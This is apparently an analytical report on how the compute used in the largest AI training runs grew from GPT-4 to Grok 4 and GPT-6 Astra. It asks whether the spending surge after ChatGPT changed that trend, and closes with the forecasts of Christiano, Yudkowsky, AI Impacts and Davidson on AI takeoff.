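Training compute grew 6.3x a year from Gemini Ultra to Grok 3, as one would expect from the spending surge, but this growth started from a low point. For over 14 months after Gemini Ultra, no known model used more compute. If compute had grown 4x a year from GPT-4, the largest run would have reached about 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2025, five times Gemini Ultra's compute (own calculation). Grok 3 made up for the lull and was 10% to 50% above the 4x trend line. Grok 4, released less than five months later, was about 5% below it.

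GPT-4 is an awkward starting point for the opposite reason. It used over eight times as much compute as PaLM, which Google had released less than a year earlier, and starting from such a high point lowers the measured growth rate. Starting from PaLM raises the rate to 5.1x, but part of that growth comes from the jump to GPT-4, which happened before ChatGPT.

Dating models by the end of their main training run, rather than by release, makes compute growth look faster from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and slower afterward. If GPT-3 finished training within six months before its release, compute grew between 4.8x and 6.7x a year from GPT-3 to GPT-4 (own calculations). GPT-4 finished training in August 2022 and Grok 3 around the start of January 2025. Between those dates compute grew 3.3x or 3.7x a year, depending on the estimate for Grok 3. Growth therefore looks steadier by release date partly because OpenAI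 held GPT-4 back for seven months.

In 2024, Epoch AI instead projected training compute forward from GPT-3 to see whether a constant growth rate would have predicted later models. It found that growth of 4x a year gave 1 × 10^25 FLOP by GPT-4's release and 4 × 10^25 by Gemini Ultra's, while 5x a year gave 3 × 10^25 and 8 × 10^25. Both models' training compute fell between the two projections. The table extends the projection to Grok 4 (own calculations).

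| Growth from GPT-3 | Projected compute in July 2025 (FLOP) | Grok 4 compared with the projection |
|---|---|---|
| 3.2x a year | 1.2 × 10^26 | 4 times as large |
| 4x a year | 3.7 × 10^26 | 1.3 times as large |
| 5x a year | 1.2 × 10^27 | 0.4 times as large |
| 6.9x a year | 6.0 × 10^27 | 0.08 times as large |

Grok 4 is also between the 4x and 5x lines, which favors a steady trend, but Epoch AI chose those rates after seeing GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra. The first and last rows instead use Epoch AI's rates from data that end in mid-2020. Their projections for July 2025 differ by a factor of about 50, so a forecast made in 2020 would have been consistent with a sharp slowdown, a large acceleration or anything in between.

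Fits to larger groups of models depend less on any one endpoint. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a web page updated in November 2026, gives growth of 5x a year since 2020 for the five largest language models at any time. The rate for the ten largest was also 5.0x in the data ending in May 2024, so adding Grok 3, GPT-4.5 and Grok 4 left the rate almost unchanged. The updated trend probably includes little or no data from 2026, because it covers ten-thousandfold growth, which takes about 5.7 years at 5x a year. A series starting in January 2020 would therefore end in autumn 2025 (own calculation).

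The growth rate for notable models did rise, from 4.1x a year in the earlier analysis to 4.7x in Epoch AI's estimate with data up to September 2025. The newer estimate has a 90% confidence interval of 4.3x to 5.2x, although the text on the same page still gives the rate as 4.4x. This is weak evidence of an acceleration, because the selection of models also seems to have changed. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* now counts a model as notable if it cost over a million dollars to develop. Expensive models use a lot of compute and are mostly recent, so adding them would make the trend steeper even if no developer had changed its plans.

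### The trend without xAI

xAI trained both of the models that kept the series close to its old line in 2025. Without them, the largest run known by July 2025 was GPT-4.5's. Even with the higher estimate for that model, compute grew only tenfold in the 28 months after GPT-4's release, or 2.7x a year (own calculation). Epoch AI's estimate for Claude Opus 4, from OpenAI's rival Anthropic, is about 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP. It calls that estimate speculative, and it would not raise the rate.

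A measure of the largest training run by any developer should include xAI. But a trend that depends on one company is fragile, and xAI did not exist when ChatGPT came out. The established developers' largest runs fell behind the earlier trend during the years when their spending rose fastest.

The largest models were not always the best ones. According to Epoch AI, most state-of-the-art models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its compute. That is growth of under 1.6x a year (own calculation). GPT-5, OpenAI's main release of 2025, probably used less compute than GPT-4.5, because OpenAI put more effort into the later stages of training. The trend in the largest runs would have been a poor guide in 2024 and 2025 for a regulator who wanted to know how much compute the most capable models use.

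### What the data could have detected

Finding no break is informative only if the test would probably have detected a real one. If growth had risen from 4x to 8x a year as soon as GPT-4 came out, the largest run in July 2025 would have used about 2.6 × 10^27 FLOP, five times as much as Grok 4. The table shows this case and others in which growth speeds up later or by less. The later starting dates are January 2024, about when chips newly bought for existing buildings could first have affected a released model, and January 2025, about when new data centers could have. All cases assume growth of 4x a year before the change (own calculations).

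| Growth speeds up in | Largest run in July 2025 at 6x a year | Compared with Grok 4 | Largest run in July 2025 at 8x a year | Compared with Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 1.3 × 10^27 | 2.7 times | 2.6 × 10^27 | 5.2 times |
| January 2024 | 9.7 × 10^26 | 1.9 times | 1.5 × 10^27 | 3.0 times |
| January 2025 | 6.5 × 10^26 | 1.3 times | 7.5 × 10^26 | 1.5 times |

The size of the gap that can be detected depends on the errors in the compute estimates. Epoch AI labels an estimate "Confident" if it should be within a factor of 3 of the true value, "Likely" within a factor of 10 and "Speculative" within a factor of 30. Suppose the estimates for GPT-4 and Grok 4 are both "Confident", each range has a 90% chance of containing the true value, and the errors are independent. The ratio between the two models' training compute could then be wrong by a factor of about 4.7 (3 to the power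 √2), and average growth from GPT-4 to Grok 4 could be anywhere from 2.0x to 7.6x a year (own calculations).

Only growth of 8x a year starting in March 2023 would have left a gap larger than 4.7. That is one of the least likely cases, because few chips bought with the new money could have arrived by then. A company could have reallocated existing chips that early, but reallocation could not have sustained a doubled growth rate for two years. The data therefore rule out little beyond what delivery lags already made unlikely.

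A one-time jump in training compute is also hard to detect. A tripling at any point before July 2025 would have put the largest run at about 1.6 × 10^27 FLOP, three times the compute used for Grok 4. That gap would be visible in the best estimates but within their combined error. A single doubling would look the same as an ordinary error in estimating chip speed or training time.

A change that began in January 2025 would take years to confirm. If growth had doubled to 8x a year, the largest run would reach 4.7 times the old trend only in spring 2027. If growth had risen to 6x a year, it would do so only in late 2028 (own calculations). Accurate estimates for several more frontier runs would make it possible to confirm the change sooner, because their independent errors would partly cancel.

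The larger difficulty is that there are so few frontier runs. Since GPT-4, only three models have clearly exceeded the previous record for training compute: Gemini Ultra, Grok 3 and Grok 4. xAI released the last two within five months of each other, and the compute estimate for one is based partly on the estimate for the other. Including dozens of smaller models makes the fitted trend line more precise, but the data still contain only three record runs since GPT-4.

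Epoch AI gives a single figure for Grok 4's training compute, but outside estimates vary widely. Transformer reports that some people think xAI has completed a run of 10^27 FLOP, a claim it considers dubious, while other estimates are closer to 10^26. The higher figure would mean growth of 5.3x a year since GPT-4, a modest acceleration, and the lower one 2.0x, a severe slowdown (own calculations).

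### What counts as training compute

Even a developer with complete records would have to decide what to count as training compute. Until late 2024, developers typically used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining a language model as for post-training, which covers all later improvements. Researchers then found ways to get large gains from reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and receives a reward for good answers. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers can increase this kind of compute tenfold every four months.

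At that rate, post-training compute would have grown from 1% to 100% of pretraining compute in eight months (own calculation). Omitting it before 2024 barely changed the total, but by mid-2025 omitting it could have missed up to half of a model's training compute. Comparing only the pretraining compute of GPT-4 and a later model would then understate growth. Counting reinforcement learning for xAI but not for OpenAI would be equally misleading.

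OpenAI's o1 and o3 rely heavily on reinforcement learning. Epoch AI did not use test scores to estimate their training compute because the models also use extra computing power while answering. It had no figure for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro for the same reason. The trend is therefore most likely to leave out the models that best represent the new way of training.

A similar problem arises when a developer uses a large model to write training material for a smaller one. Epoch AI asks whether the smaller model's total should then include the compute used to train the larger one. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), GPT-6 Astra is the first model for which OpenAI gave other models a significant part in supervising training. Whether to count those models' compute as well is a matter of definition, but the same definition has to apply to earlier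 and later models.

### The missing estimates for 2026

The best evidence on new data centers would come from models released in 2026, but their developers haven't disclosed their training compute. Epoch AI identified Grok 3 as the first model above 10^26 FLOP and projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027. Its table, which runs to September 2025, includes three, so most of the models needed to continue the series have no published figure.

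By the end of 2025, data centers could support larger training runs than Grok 4's. *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025) estimates that Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta site could perform about 70 runs the size of GPT-4's in 90 to 100 days. A single run using the whole site for that long would reach about 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP, or three times Grok 4's training compute (own calculation). This capacity is not evidence that anyone trained such a model.

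Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer in 2025 that he didn't expect a new pretraining run of 10^27 FLOP until 2027. Growth of 4x a year from GPT-4 would have reached that size by the end of 2025. If the first run of that size arrived in January 2027, average growth since GPT-4 would be about 2.8x a year (own calculations). His forecast covers only pretraining, so total training compute could grow faster.

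GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, allows a rough check of the trend. Axios reports that it was OpenAI's largest training run so far and used more than 100,000 GPUs at the Stargate site in Texas. According to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used*, they were Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, and OpenAI had never before trained a model on more than 100,000. Neither article gives the length of the run or its total FLOP.

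The table shows how much training compute 100,000 Blackwell chips could have supplied if each was about 2.5 times as fast as an H100 and ran at 40% of its top speed. The shorter run is as long as GPT-4's. The longer one is nine months, which Epoch AI considers about the longest worthwhile run. Blackwell chips can also work about twice as fast in a less precise number format. The results are this report's own calculations.

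| Length of run | Number format | Training compute (FLOP) | Average growth since GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95 days | Standard | 8 × 10^26 | 2.9x a year |
| Nine months | Standard | 2.4 × 10^27 | 3.9x a year |
| Nine months | Less precise | 4.7 × 10^27 | 4.8x a year |

If training compute had grown 4x a year from GPT-4, a run would have reached about 2.6 × 10^27 FLOP by Astra's release. Astra probably used less, unless OpenAI trained it for most of a year or used the faster number format. xAI had assembled 100,000 H100s in Memphis two years earlier, so the number of chips in a single run may have changed little while each chip became faster.

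If growth had doubled to 8x a year in January 2025, the largest run would have reached about 8 × 10^27 FLOP by September 2026, well above even the highest figure in the table. Astra is evidence against such a doubling, provided that no other company secretly trained a much larger model and OpenAI did not use far more than 100,000 chips. It doesn't rule out a smaller acceleration, because the lowest and highest figures in the table differ by a factor of almost six. Uncertainty about the run's length contributes a factor of almost three, and OpenAI could disclose the length without revealing how it trained the model.

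## Why more money did not mean faster growth

Worldwide spending on AI chips was about sixteen times as high in the last quarter of 2025 as in the first quarter of 2023, yet the compute used in the largest training runs kept growing at roughly its old rate. Very little of the money went into these runs. The 200,000 H100s that xAI used to train Grok 4 cost less than 5% of what the world spent on AI chips in 2024 (own calculation). Most of the other chips served users, ran experiments or belonged to companies that were not training frontier models.

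### What determines the size of a run

The training compute of one run is the product of five quantities:

C = M × p × s × T × u

Here M is the amount a developer has spent on its chips, p is the peak operations per second each dollar bought, and s is the share of the chips assigned to the run. T is the length of the run in seconds, and u is the fraction of peak speed the chips reach in practice.

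xAI's chips for Grok 4 cost $5.6 billion at $28,000 each, the price Epoch AI uses for an H100 in 2024. An H100 has a peak speed of about 10^15 FLOP per second, so each dollar bought about 3.6 × 10^10 FLOP per second. If the training run used all the chips for 51 days at 40% of peak speed, it performed about 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP, compared with the published estimate of 5.0 × 10^26 (own calculations).

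Growth factors multiply in the same way. From 2023 to 2025, the performance bought by the average dollar spent on AI chips grew about 1.49x a year (90% confidence interval: 1.36x to 1.66x). Training runs have grown about 1.4x longer each year. If s and u stay the same, training compute can grow 4.5x a year only if chip spending per run grows by 4.5 ÷ (1.49 × 1.4), or about 2.2x a year. Growth of 4x a year requires spending per run to grow about 1.9x a year (own calculations).

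Developers were already raising their spending that fast before the surge. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimated costs for models that were among the ten largest at release, up to the end of 2023. The cost of buying the hardware for a run grew 2.5x a year (90% confidence interval: 2.1x to 3.0x). Amortized cost, which counts only energy and the value the hardware loses during the run, grew 2.4x a year. GPT-4's hardware cost about $800 million to buy, but the amortized cost of its run was about $40 million.

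The cost of the record run does not seem to have risen faster since then. Epoch AI's $490 million estimate for Grok 4 implies about $2 per chip-hour, which looks like a rental price. Cottier and colleagues found that estimates from rental prices were about twice as high as amortized costs, so the comparable figure for GPT-4 is the rental-based one, around $80 million. On that rough basis, the cost of the record run grew about 2.2x a year between the two models (own calculations). Cottier and colleagues cite a higher forecast by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that a single run would cost close to a billion dollars in 2024.

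### What the calculation assumes

The identity is exact for any single run, but the growth rates above come from different sets of models and chips. Combining them assumes that a frontier developer buys the same mix of chips as everyone else at the same prices. It also assumes that the value of a developer's chips grows as fast as its yearly purchases, which is true only when growth is steady. Chips are also only part of the cost. Cottier and colleagues estimate that they make up 44% of the amortized cost of hardware and energy, and that the rest of the server makes up 29%.

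Spending also affects performance per dollar. When demand outruns supply, sellers can raise their prices, so some of the extra money goes to higher prices instead of more computing power. Epoch AI reports that the hourly price of renting a GPU rose by about 30% in early 2026 as OpenAI and Anthropic competed for capacity. Performance per dollar also depends on the type of work. In the year to late 2026, the capacity of the world's chips to serve AI agents grew 4.6x, according to Epoch AI, while their computing power grew only 2.6x.

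Measuring the factors separately gives a similar result. For the largest models since 2018, Epoch AI finds that the number of chips in a run grew 1.69x a year, the speed of each chip 1.41x and training time 1.53x. The fraction of peak speed that the chips achieved rose about 1.1x a year, based on only 22 models. The four rates multiply to about 4.0x a year (own calculation), close to the 4.2x that Epoch AI measures directly. More chips account for about 40% of the growth, so even before the surge, more than half came from faster chips and longer runs.

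### Spending rose fastest when chips improved least

Total chip spending grew about 2.7x a year from early 2023 to the end of 2025, faster than the 2.2x needed for a single training run. But during 2025 it grew only about 1.6x. The table splits the growth in computing power sold into spending and performance per dollar. It uses Epoch AI's quarterly estimates, and the first row covers three quarters converted to a yearly rate (own calculations).

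| Period | Chip spending | Performance per dollar | Computing power sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| First to last quarter of 2023 | 6.6x | 0.97x | 6.4x |
| Last quarter of 2023 to last quarter of 2024 | 2.5x | 1.4x | 3.6x |
| Last quarter of 2024 to last quarter of 2025 | 1.6x | 1.8x | 2.8x |

From 2023 to mid-2024, chip performance per dollar grew only about 6% a year. Buyers had moved from the A100 to the H100, which was more than three times as fast but cost more than twice as much. At that pace of improvement, increasing training compute by 4.5x a year would have required spending per run to triple annually. So part of the new money made up for slow progress in chips.

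The situation reversed in 2025, when most spending shifted to Nvidia's Blackwell chips and the average dollar bought 91% more performance than in 2024. For training compute to grow 4.5x, spending per run then had to rise only about 1.7x, close to the actual rise in total spending (own calculations). The slowdown in spending growth that year was therefore not a reason to expect smaller training runs.

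### A jump in capacity, then the old rate

Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the computing power chip makers sold each quarter grew about 6x in 2023 and has grown about 2.5x a year since. It found some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next chips, Rubin. The figures in the table above are higher for 2024 and 2025, partly because they stop before the slower quarters of 2026.

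The jump in 2023 was a level shift, not a rate change, if growth then returned to its earlier rate. In an older Epoch AI series, the total computing power of Nvidia's chips in use grew about 2.5x a year from the end of 2019 to the end of 2022 (own calculation). When growth is steady, yearly sales grow at the same rate as the total, so capacity sold was probably growing about 2.5x a year before the surge too.

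The size of the shift is less certain because 2022 was a weak year for Nvidia's chip sales. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia sold chips equivalent to about 71,000 H100s in the second quarter of 2022, 77,000 in the fourth quarter, and 450,000 in the fourth quarter of 2023. Sales in late 2023 were about 2.3 times what growth of 2.5x a year would have produced from the fourth quarter of 2022, or about 1.6 times if measured from the second quarter (own calculations). Either way, the surge put capacity six months to a year ahead of its old path.

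The earlier growth rate could also be wrong, because the older series contains less than half as many H100-generation chips by the end of 2023 as the newer sales estimates do. But the rate would have to be far from 2.5x to change the conclusion. The growth rate would show a lasting change only if growth had been much slower before 2023 or much faster after it.

This partly explains why the trend in training compute shows no break. Even if the whole jump in capacity had gone to the largest run, that run would have roughly doubled in size, and the compute estimates are too rough to show a single doubling.

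### From GPT-4 to Grok 4

The table applies the identity to the two models. GPT-4's chip count comes from leaked data cited by Transformer, and the fractions of peak speed are the values needed to match the published totals (own calculations).

| Factor | GPT-4 | Grok 4 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 25,000 A100s | 200,000 H100s | 8x |
| Speed of each chip, relative to an A100 | 1 | 3.2 | 3.2x |
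| Length of run | 95 days | 51 days | 0.54x |
| Fraction of peak speed | 33% | 56% | 1.7x |
| Training compute (FLOP) | 2.1 × 10^25 | 5.0 × 10^26 | 24x |

The figures for Grok 4 are less certain than they look because outside estimates establish only the total chip-hours. If xAI used half as many chips for twice as long, the total would stay the same, but the changes in the first and third rows would be 4x and 1.1x.

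Spending on the record run's hardware did rise quickly. At the chip prices in Epoch AI's sales data, it went from $0.3 billion to $5 billion, or about 3.4x a year. Full hardware costs, including servers and networking, grew more slowly, at about 2.5x a year, from $800 million for GPT-4 to about $7 billion for Colossus 1 (own calculations). Both rates are above the 2.2x a year needed for compute to grow 4.5x a year, but the later run was also much shorter than the trend in training time would suggest.

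xAI had enough chips to raise the training compute record well above the previous trend. If the length of its training run had followed the trend, the run would have lasted about 207 days. By starting in February 2025, when its cluster reached full size, xAI could have released a model trained with between 1.4 × 10^27 and 2.0 × 10^27 FLOP in late October, which would have meant growth of 5.0x to 5.7x a year since GPT-4 (own calculations). At least one developer therefore had the money for a modest acceleration. xAI instead released a smaller model in July, probably because waiting another three and a half months would have left it without a competitive product.

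### How OpenAI divided its compute

The best evidence of what a developer did with its new chips comes from OpenAI, which disclosed that its data centers drew 0.2 gigawatts of power at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates from these figures that OpenAI's computing capacity grew about 17-fold in two years, or roughly 4x a year. At that rate, a developer can increase the compute used in its largest training run 4x a year without giving the run a larger share of its chips.

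OpenAI spent $16.3 billion on cloud computing in 2025, up from $6.8 billion in 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). About half went to research and development, which includes training, down from a larger share in 2024. The other half went to inference, running finished models for users. As ChatGPT's audience grew, serving it took up a growing share of OpenAI's computing fleet, which was quadrupling every year.

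Most of the research compute did not go into final training runs either. Epoch AI concludes from media reports that OpenAI used most of its fleet in 2024 for experiments, including small-scale trials of new methods, the production of artificial training data and basic research. The fleet probably averaged about 214,000 H100-equivalents that year. Training GPT-4.5 would have taken only 2% to 8% of the fleet's time over the year, depending on which estimate of its training compute is right (own calculations, assuming 40% of peak speed).

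Two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, show the same pattern as OpenAI. Both disclosed their research spending as they prepared to go public. Epoch AI compared this spending with the estimated cost of their published models and found that final training runs took up a minority of the research compute at both companies.

The final training run may once have taken a larger share of compute. For models of the GPT-3 and GPT-4 era, Cottier and colleagues assumed that developing a model took 1.2 to 4 times as much compute as its final run, so the run made up between 25% and 83% of the total. Their range covers work on a single model, while OpenAI's research budget covers many projects, so the two aren't strictly comparable. Still, the difference is large enough to suggest that the share s fell as investment grew.

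Developers spend money on experiments partly to make large training runs worth doing. Transformer reports that Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, described developers testing their methods on a small scale before they commit to a long and expensive run. A developer who skips this step can end up with a huge model that is no better than a smaller one. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University thinks something like this happened with Grok 4, where xAI "tried to brute force their way to a result".

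### Why GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and GPT-5 that summer, but GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5. Each earlier GPT model had used roughly a hundred times as much compute as the one before. If GPT-5 had continued that pattern, its main training run would have needed about 10^27 FLOP.

OpenAI did not have enough chips for the larger run. Continuing the pattern of a hundredfold increase every two years would require computing capacity to grow tenfold a year, which Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer was unrealistic. A hundredfold increase every three years needs almost fivefold growth a year. At the fourfold annual growth OpenAI achieved, a hundredfold increase takes about 3.3 years, so OpenAI would have been ready for a model a hundred times the size of GPT-4 around July 2026 (own calculation). It released GPT-6 Astra, its largest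 run so far, that September.

GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5 because of cost, not the shortage. OpenAI had more chips in the summer of 2025 than when it trained GPT-4.5, but developers had found that reinforcement learning could improve a finished model about as much as a larger main run could, for a small fraction of the cost. GPT-4.5 had also weakened the case for larger models. In You's view, OpenAI judged it worse at coding than a smaller model from Anthropic.

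OpenAI was also under pressure to release something better soon. It could have waited another year for the chips to train a much larger model, but reinforcement learning gave it a stronger model by the summer with a smaller main training run. It used the compute it saved for other work, including experiments and the inference that brought in revenue.

This was a choice about s, the share of chips given to one run, which more money does not automatically raise. When extra compute is more useful for post-training or serving customers, a richer developer will use it there. Bob McGrew, formerly OpenAI's chief research officer, expected the balance to shift back once the easy gains from reinforcement learning ran out. Astra fits his view, though one model is weak evidence.

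### More developers at the frontier

Competition for ChatGPT's market brought in more money but also divided it among companies that were repeating what OpenAI had already done. Google matched GPT-4's training compute with Gemini Ultra in 2023. In 2024, Meta trained Llama 3 405B on 16,000 H100s, with about twice as much compute as GPT-4, and xAI trained Grok 2 on 20,000 rented H100s. Anthropic had reached the same scale by 2025. Five developers with $2 billion of chips each can train five large models, but none of their runs will be as large as one that used all $10 billion of chips.

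The table shows how much computing power the five leading developers had for research and inference, in H100-equivalents. The estimates come from Epoch AI's documentation and announcement of the data, and the totals and growth factors are this report's own calculations. xAI is now called SpaceXAI.

| Developer | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 386,000 | 1,740,000 | 4.5x |
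| Google DeepMind | 420,000 | 1,580,000 | 3.8x |
| Anthropic | 209,000 | 1,190,000 | 5.7x |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 248,000 | 996,000 | 4.0x |
| xAI | 203,000 | 635,000 | 3.1x |
| Total | 1,466,000 | 6,141,000 | 4.2x |

xAI had the least compute at the end of both years, yet it trained the largest known model of 2025. The estimates for Google DeepMind and Meta are rough, with the upper end of each range at least two and a half times the lower end, but xAI was probably last in any case. The size of a developer's largest run clearly depended more on its strategy than on its total compute.

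Meta's largest disclosed training run of 2025, Llama 4 Behemoth, used less than 5% of the computing power the company owned at the end of 2024 (own calculation). Meta had built a cluster of 100,000 H100s late that year, but it trained Behemoth on 32,000. It never released the model.

### Compute outside the leading developers

The five developers together had about 38% of the world's running AI chips at the end of 2025 if chips take three months to install, or about half if they take six (own calculation). Their share had been roughly 27% a year earlier, so most of the investment in the 2023 and 2024 surge went to chips that the leading developers did not use.

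Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. But ownership is a misleading guide to how much computing power each developer can use for frontier training, because OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of what they use, and the largest owners have many other uses for theirs.

Google is the clearest case. It owned about a quarter of the world's AI computing power, but its finance chief said that around half of its machine learning capacity went to its cloud business, which rents much of that capacity to other companies. Epoch AI estimates that DeepMind could use 46% of Google's running chips, with a range of 32% to 67%. That share includes the chips that run Gemini for its users.

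Recommendation systems used about half of Meta's chips in 2025. Early that year, Meta said most of its capex would go to its core business rather than generative AI. Totals for the AI boom include this kind of spending, even though it doesn't pay for training larger language models.

Epoch AI says the remaining chips probably go to smaller developers of language models, companies that run openly available models, and makers of AI for images, video and biology, but it doesn't estimate their shares. Some of this demand would exist without ChatGPT, but much of it comes from the same enthusiasm that followed ChatGPT's release, spread over thousands of companies that will never attempt a record-size training run.

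### Whether the surge kept the trend going

The surge may have had little effect on the largest training runs because developers spent the money on other things. It is also possible that growth in training compute would have slowed without the surge, and that the extra money kept it on trend. Choosing between these explanations requires an estimate of how fast spending per run would have grown without the surge.

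Each row of the table uses a different growth rate from before the surge, with the same gains from better chips and longer training runs. The rate for AI clusters comes from Epoch AI's finding that the cost of leading clusters doubled every 13 months. The other results are this report's own calculations, starting from GPT-4.

| Spending that sets the pace | Growth in spending per run | Growth in largest run | Largest run in July 2025 (FLOP) |
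|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware for frontier runs, 2016 to 2023 | 2.5x | 5.2x | 9.7 × 10^26 |
| Leading AI clusters, 2019 to early 2025 | 1.9x | 4.0x | 5.1 × 10^26 |
| Capex of Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft, 2017 to 2022 | 1.2x | 2.5x | 1.8 × 10^26 |

Grok 4 was trained with 5.0 × 10^26 FLOP, almost exactly the figure in the middle row. If developers had kept raising their spending at their previous rate, they could have stayed on the old trend without the surge. If their budgets had grown only as fast as the total capex of the large technology companies, the largest training run in July 2025 would have used about a third as much compute as Grok 4. The middle row's figure is slightly too high for a world without ChatGPT, because its data include two years of the surge.

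The highest rate could have continued for a few years, but not indefinitely. GPT-4's hardware cost about 3% of Microsoft's capex in 2022. If spending on the record run had grown 2.2x a year and Microsoft's capex 20% a year, as it had since 2017, the run's hardware would have cost 17% of capex in 2025 and 58% in 2027 (own calculations). A large company could therefore have paid for the trend until about 2025 by moving money from other projects, but by 2027 its total spending would have had to grow much faster.

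Without ChatGPT's success, it is hard to imagine a board approving $8 billion of hardware for one model in 2025, even if the company could afford it. Despite the surge, the established developers' largest training runs grew only about 2.7x a year after GPT-4, although they had plenty of chips for larger ones. xAI kept the record for training compute growing at its earlier rate, and investors funded xAI because of the boom that ChatGPT started.

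Each reading is therefore probably right about different companies. The surge did little to enlarge the biggest training runs at OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, because they found better uses for the chips. It kept the record for training compute close to its trend by funding a new competitor, xAI, which put nearly everything into one model. Without the surge, the record in mid-2025 would probably have been held by GPT-4.5 or a smaller model, with between a tenth and a half of Grok 4's training compute.

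This conclusion is weaker than it seems because ChatGPT also created much of the competition for chips. Without its hundreds of millions of users, OpenAI would have had fewer chips but also needed far fewer for inference, so it could have used a larger share for training. If it had, training runs might have been nearly as large, even with a much smaller AI industry.

### Evidence that could settle it

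Budgets drawn up before November 2022 would be the most useful evidence of whether the trend depended on the surge. It did not if OpenAI and Microsoft had already planned a cluster the size of Colossus 1 for 2024 or 2025, but it probably did if their planned clusters were much smaller. The companies haven't published such plans, though lawsuits and share offerings have already revealed other figures, including some of the spending data used here.

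The share of its chips that each developer used for its largest run would also help show what limited growth. A developer short of money should put as much of its fleet as it can into one run, so a high and rising share would mean that money was the limit. The estimated shares for OpenAI and Meta are low. By the end of 2025, the half of OpenAI's fleet that it used for research could have completed a run of 10^27 FLOP in about a month (own calculation). But OpenAI's chips were spread across many sites, so a low share could also mean that it lacked a large enough site.

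If developers soon fill each record data center that Epoch AI tracks with a single training run, then a lack of large sites was holding them back. In that case, the investment surge raised the growth trend in training compute by paying for those sites. So far, developers don't seem to be filling them. Astra used somewhat more than 100,000 Blackwell chips, equivalent to roughly 250,000 H100s, or about a third of the capacity of the largest site four months earlier (own calculation).

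The strongest test will come when spending growth slows. Epoch AI considers a case in which OpenAI and Anthropic together use 20% of the world's AI computing power and quadruple their use every year while the world total triples. Their share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80% within five. After that, they could no longer grow faster than the total. To keep quadrupling their computing power each year, they would need the world's AI capex, perhaps $1 trillion in 2027, to more than double annually.

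Training runs are also approaching the length beyond which extending them brings no further benefit. If neither the leading developers' share of the world's chips nor the length of their runs can rise further, training compute will grow only as fast as the supply of chips, or about 2.5x a year at the current rate. Developers could delay that by moving chips from inference and experiments to their largest runs. If the record for training compute keeps growing 4x a year for several years after chip spending slows, the trend never depended much on the surge, but a slowdown within a year or two would mean that the spending was sustaining it.

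## What the episode shows about spending that follows results

Between 2018 and early 2023, several researchers predicted how spending on AI would change once it produced striking results. Some expected budgets to grow steadily as AI became more useful. Others thought a single result could persuade a company to multiply its spending almost at once. The years after ChatGPT are the first good test of these predictions.

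### What the forecasters expected

In September 2021, 14 months before ChatGPT's release, Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) debated how suddenly AI would transform the world. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had worked at OpenAI, expected AI to become useful gradually and to attract rapidly growing investment as it did. He put spending on AI research and development at about $10 billion a year and expected it to reach trillions, "largely in hopes of future profit". He thought that with that much already being spent, nobody could easily pull far ahead by spending more.

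Christiano also said he would move toward his opponent's view if the world had spent a total of $100 billion on research and then spent $1 trillion in a single year.

His opponent was Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI. Yudkowsky agreed that a slightly worse AI would usually come before a powerful one, but he thought the worse one might not lead anyone to spend more. He thought spending depended on "the exciting result which led to a boardroom decision to go all in". He imagined a company investing $100 million after such a result, or a project suddenly getting 100 times more compute.

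He also objected that investors can put a lot of money into a field and still miss the approach that turns out to matter. Someone could then spend $1 billion on that approach before anybody else had spent $100 million. He pointed to the Wright brothers, whose airplane was a tiny part of research on vehicles, and to AlphaGo, which a small team built with access to Google's chips. He doubted that AI would attract trillions of dollars at all, because regulation blocks many of the most profitable uses. The exception would be something like Bitcoin, which grew too quickly for regulators to stop.

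In *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, the research group AI Impacts was skeptical of sudden jumps in progress. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI with roughly the full range of human mental abilities. The group measures a jump by how many years of progress, at the earlier rate, happen at once. Jumps of more than about ten years are rare, and the group had verified only around five in the history of technology.

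One argument for a sudden jump in AI capability is that adding hardware alone might improve AI dramatically. AI Impacts replied that if this were a cheap way to improve AI, developers would already be using enormous amounts of hardware. A sudden gain would require the opportunity to improve AI this way to appear suddenly.

AI Impacts made a similar point about thresholds, using the example of a gun that becomes a hundred times more useful once its bullets pass 500 meters per second. Manufacturers would spend heavily to reach that speed, so the better gun would also cost far more, and value for money would rise smoothly even though bullet speed jumped. In this account, spending rises before the result because people can foresee the payoff.

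Some technological jumps came from sudden increases in investment. Nuclear weapons, which AI Impacts counts as a large jump, came from a crash program. But an extraordinary budget buys fewer years of progress in a field that is already growing fast. If a government spent $1 trillion on AI when the largest projects cost $100 million, and compute rose in proportion, the ten-thousandfold increase would equal 6.4 years of growth at 4.2x a year (own calculation).

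Tom Davidson of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy turned the question into a numerical model. According to the blog Astral Codex Ten, he released it in January 2023, after ChatGPT but before spending had visibly risen. Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, split the money spent on the largest training run into two parts:

spending on the largest run = world spending on AI computing × the largest run's share

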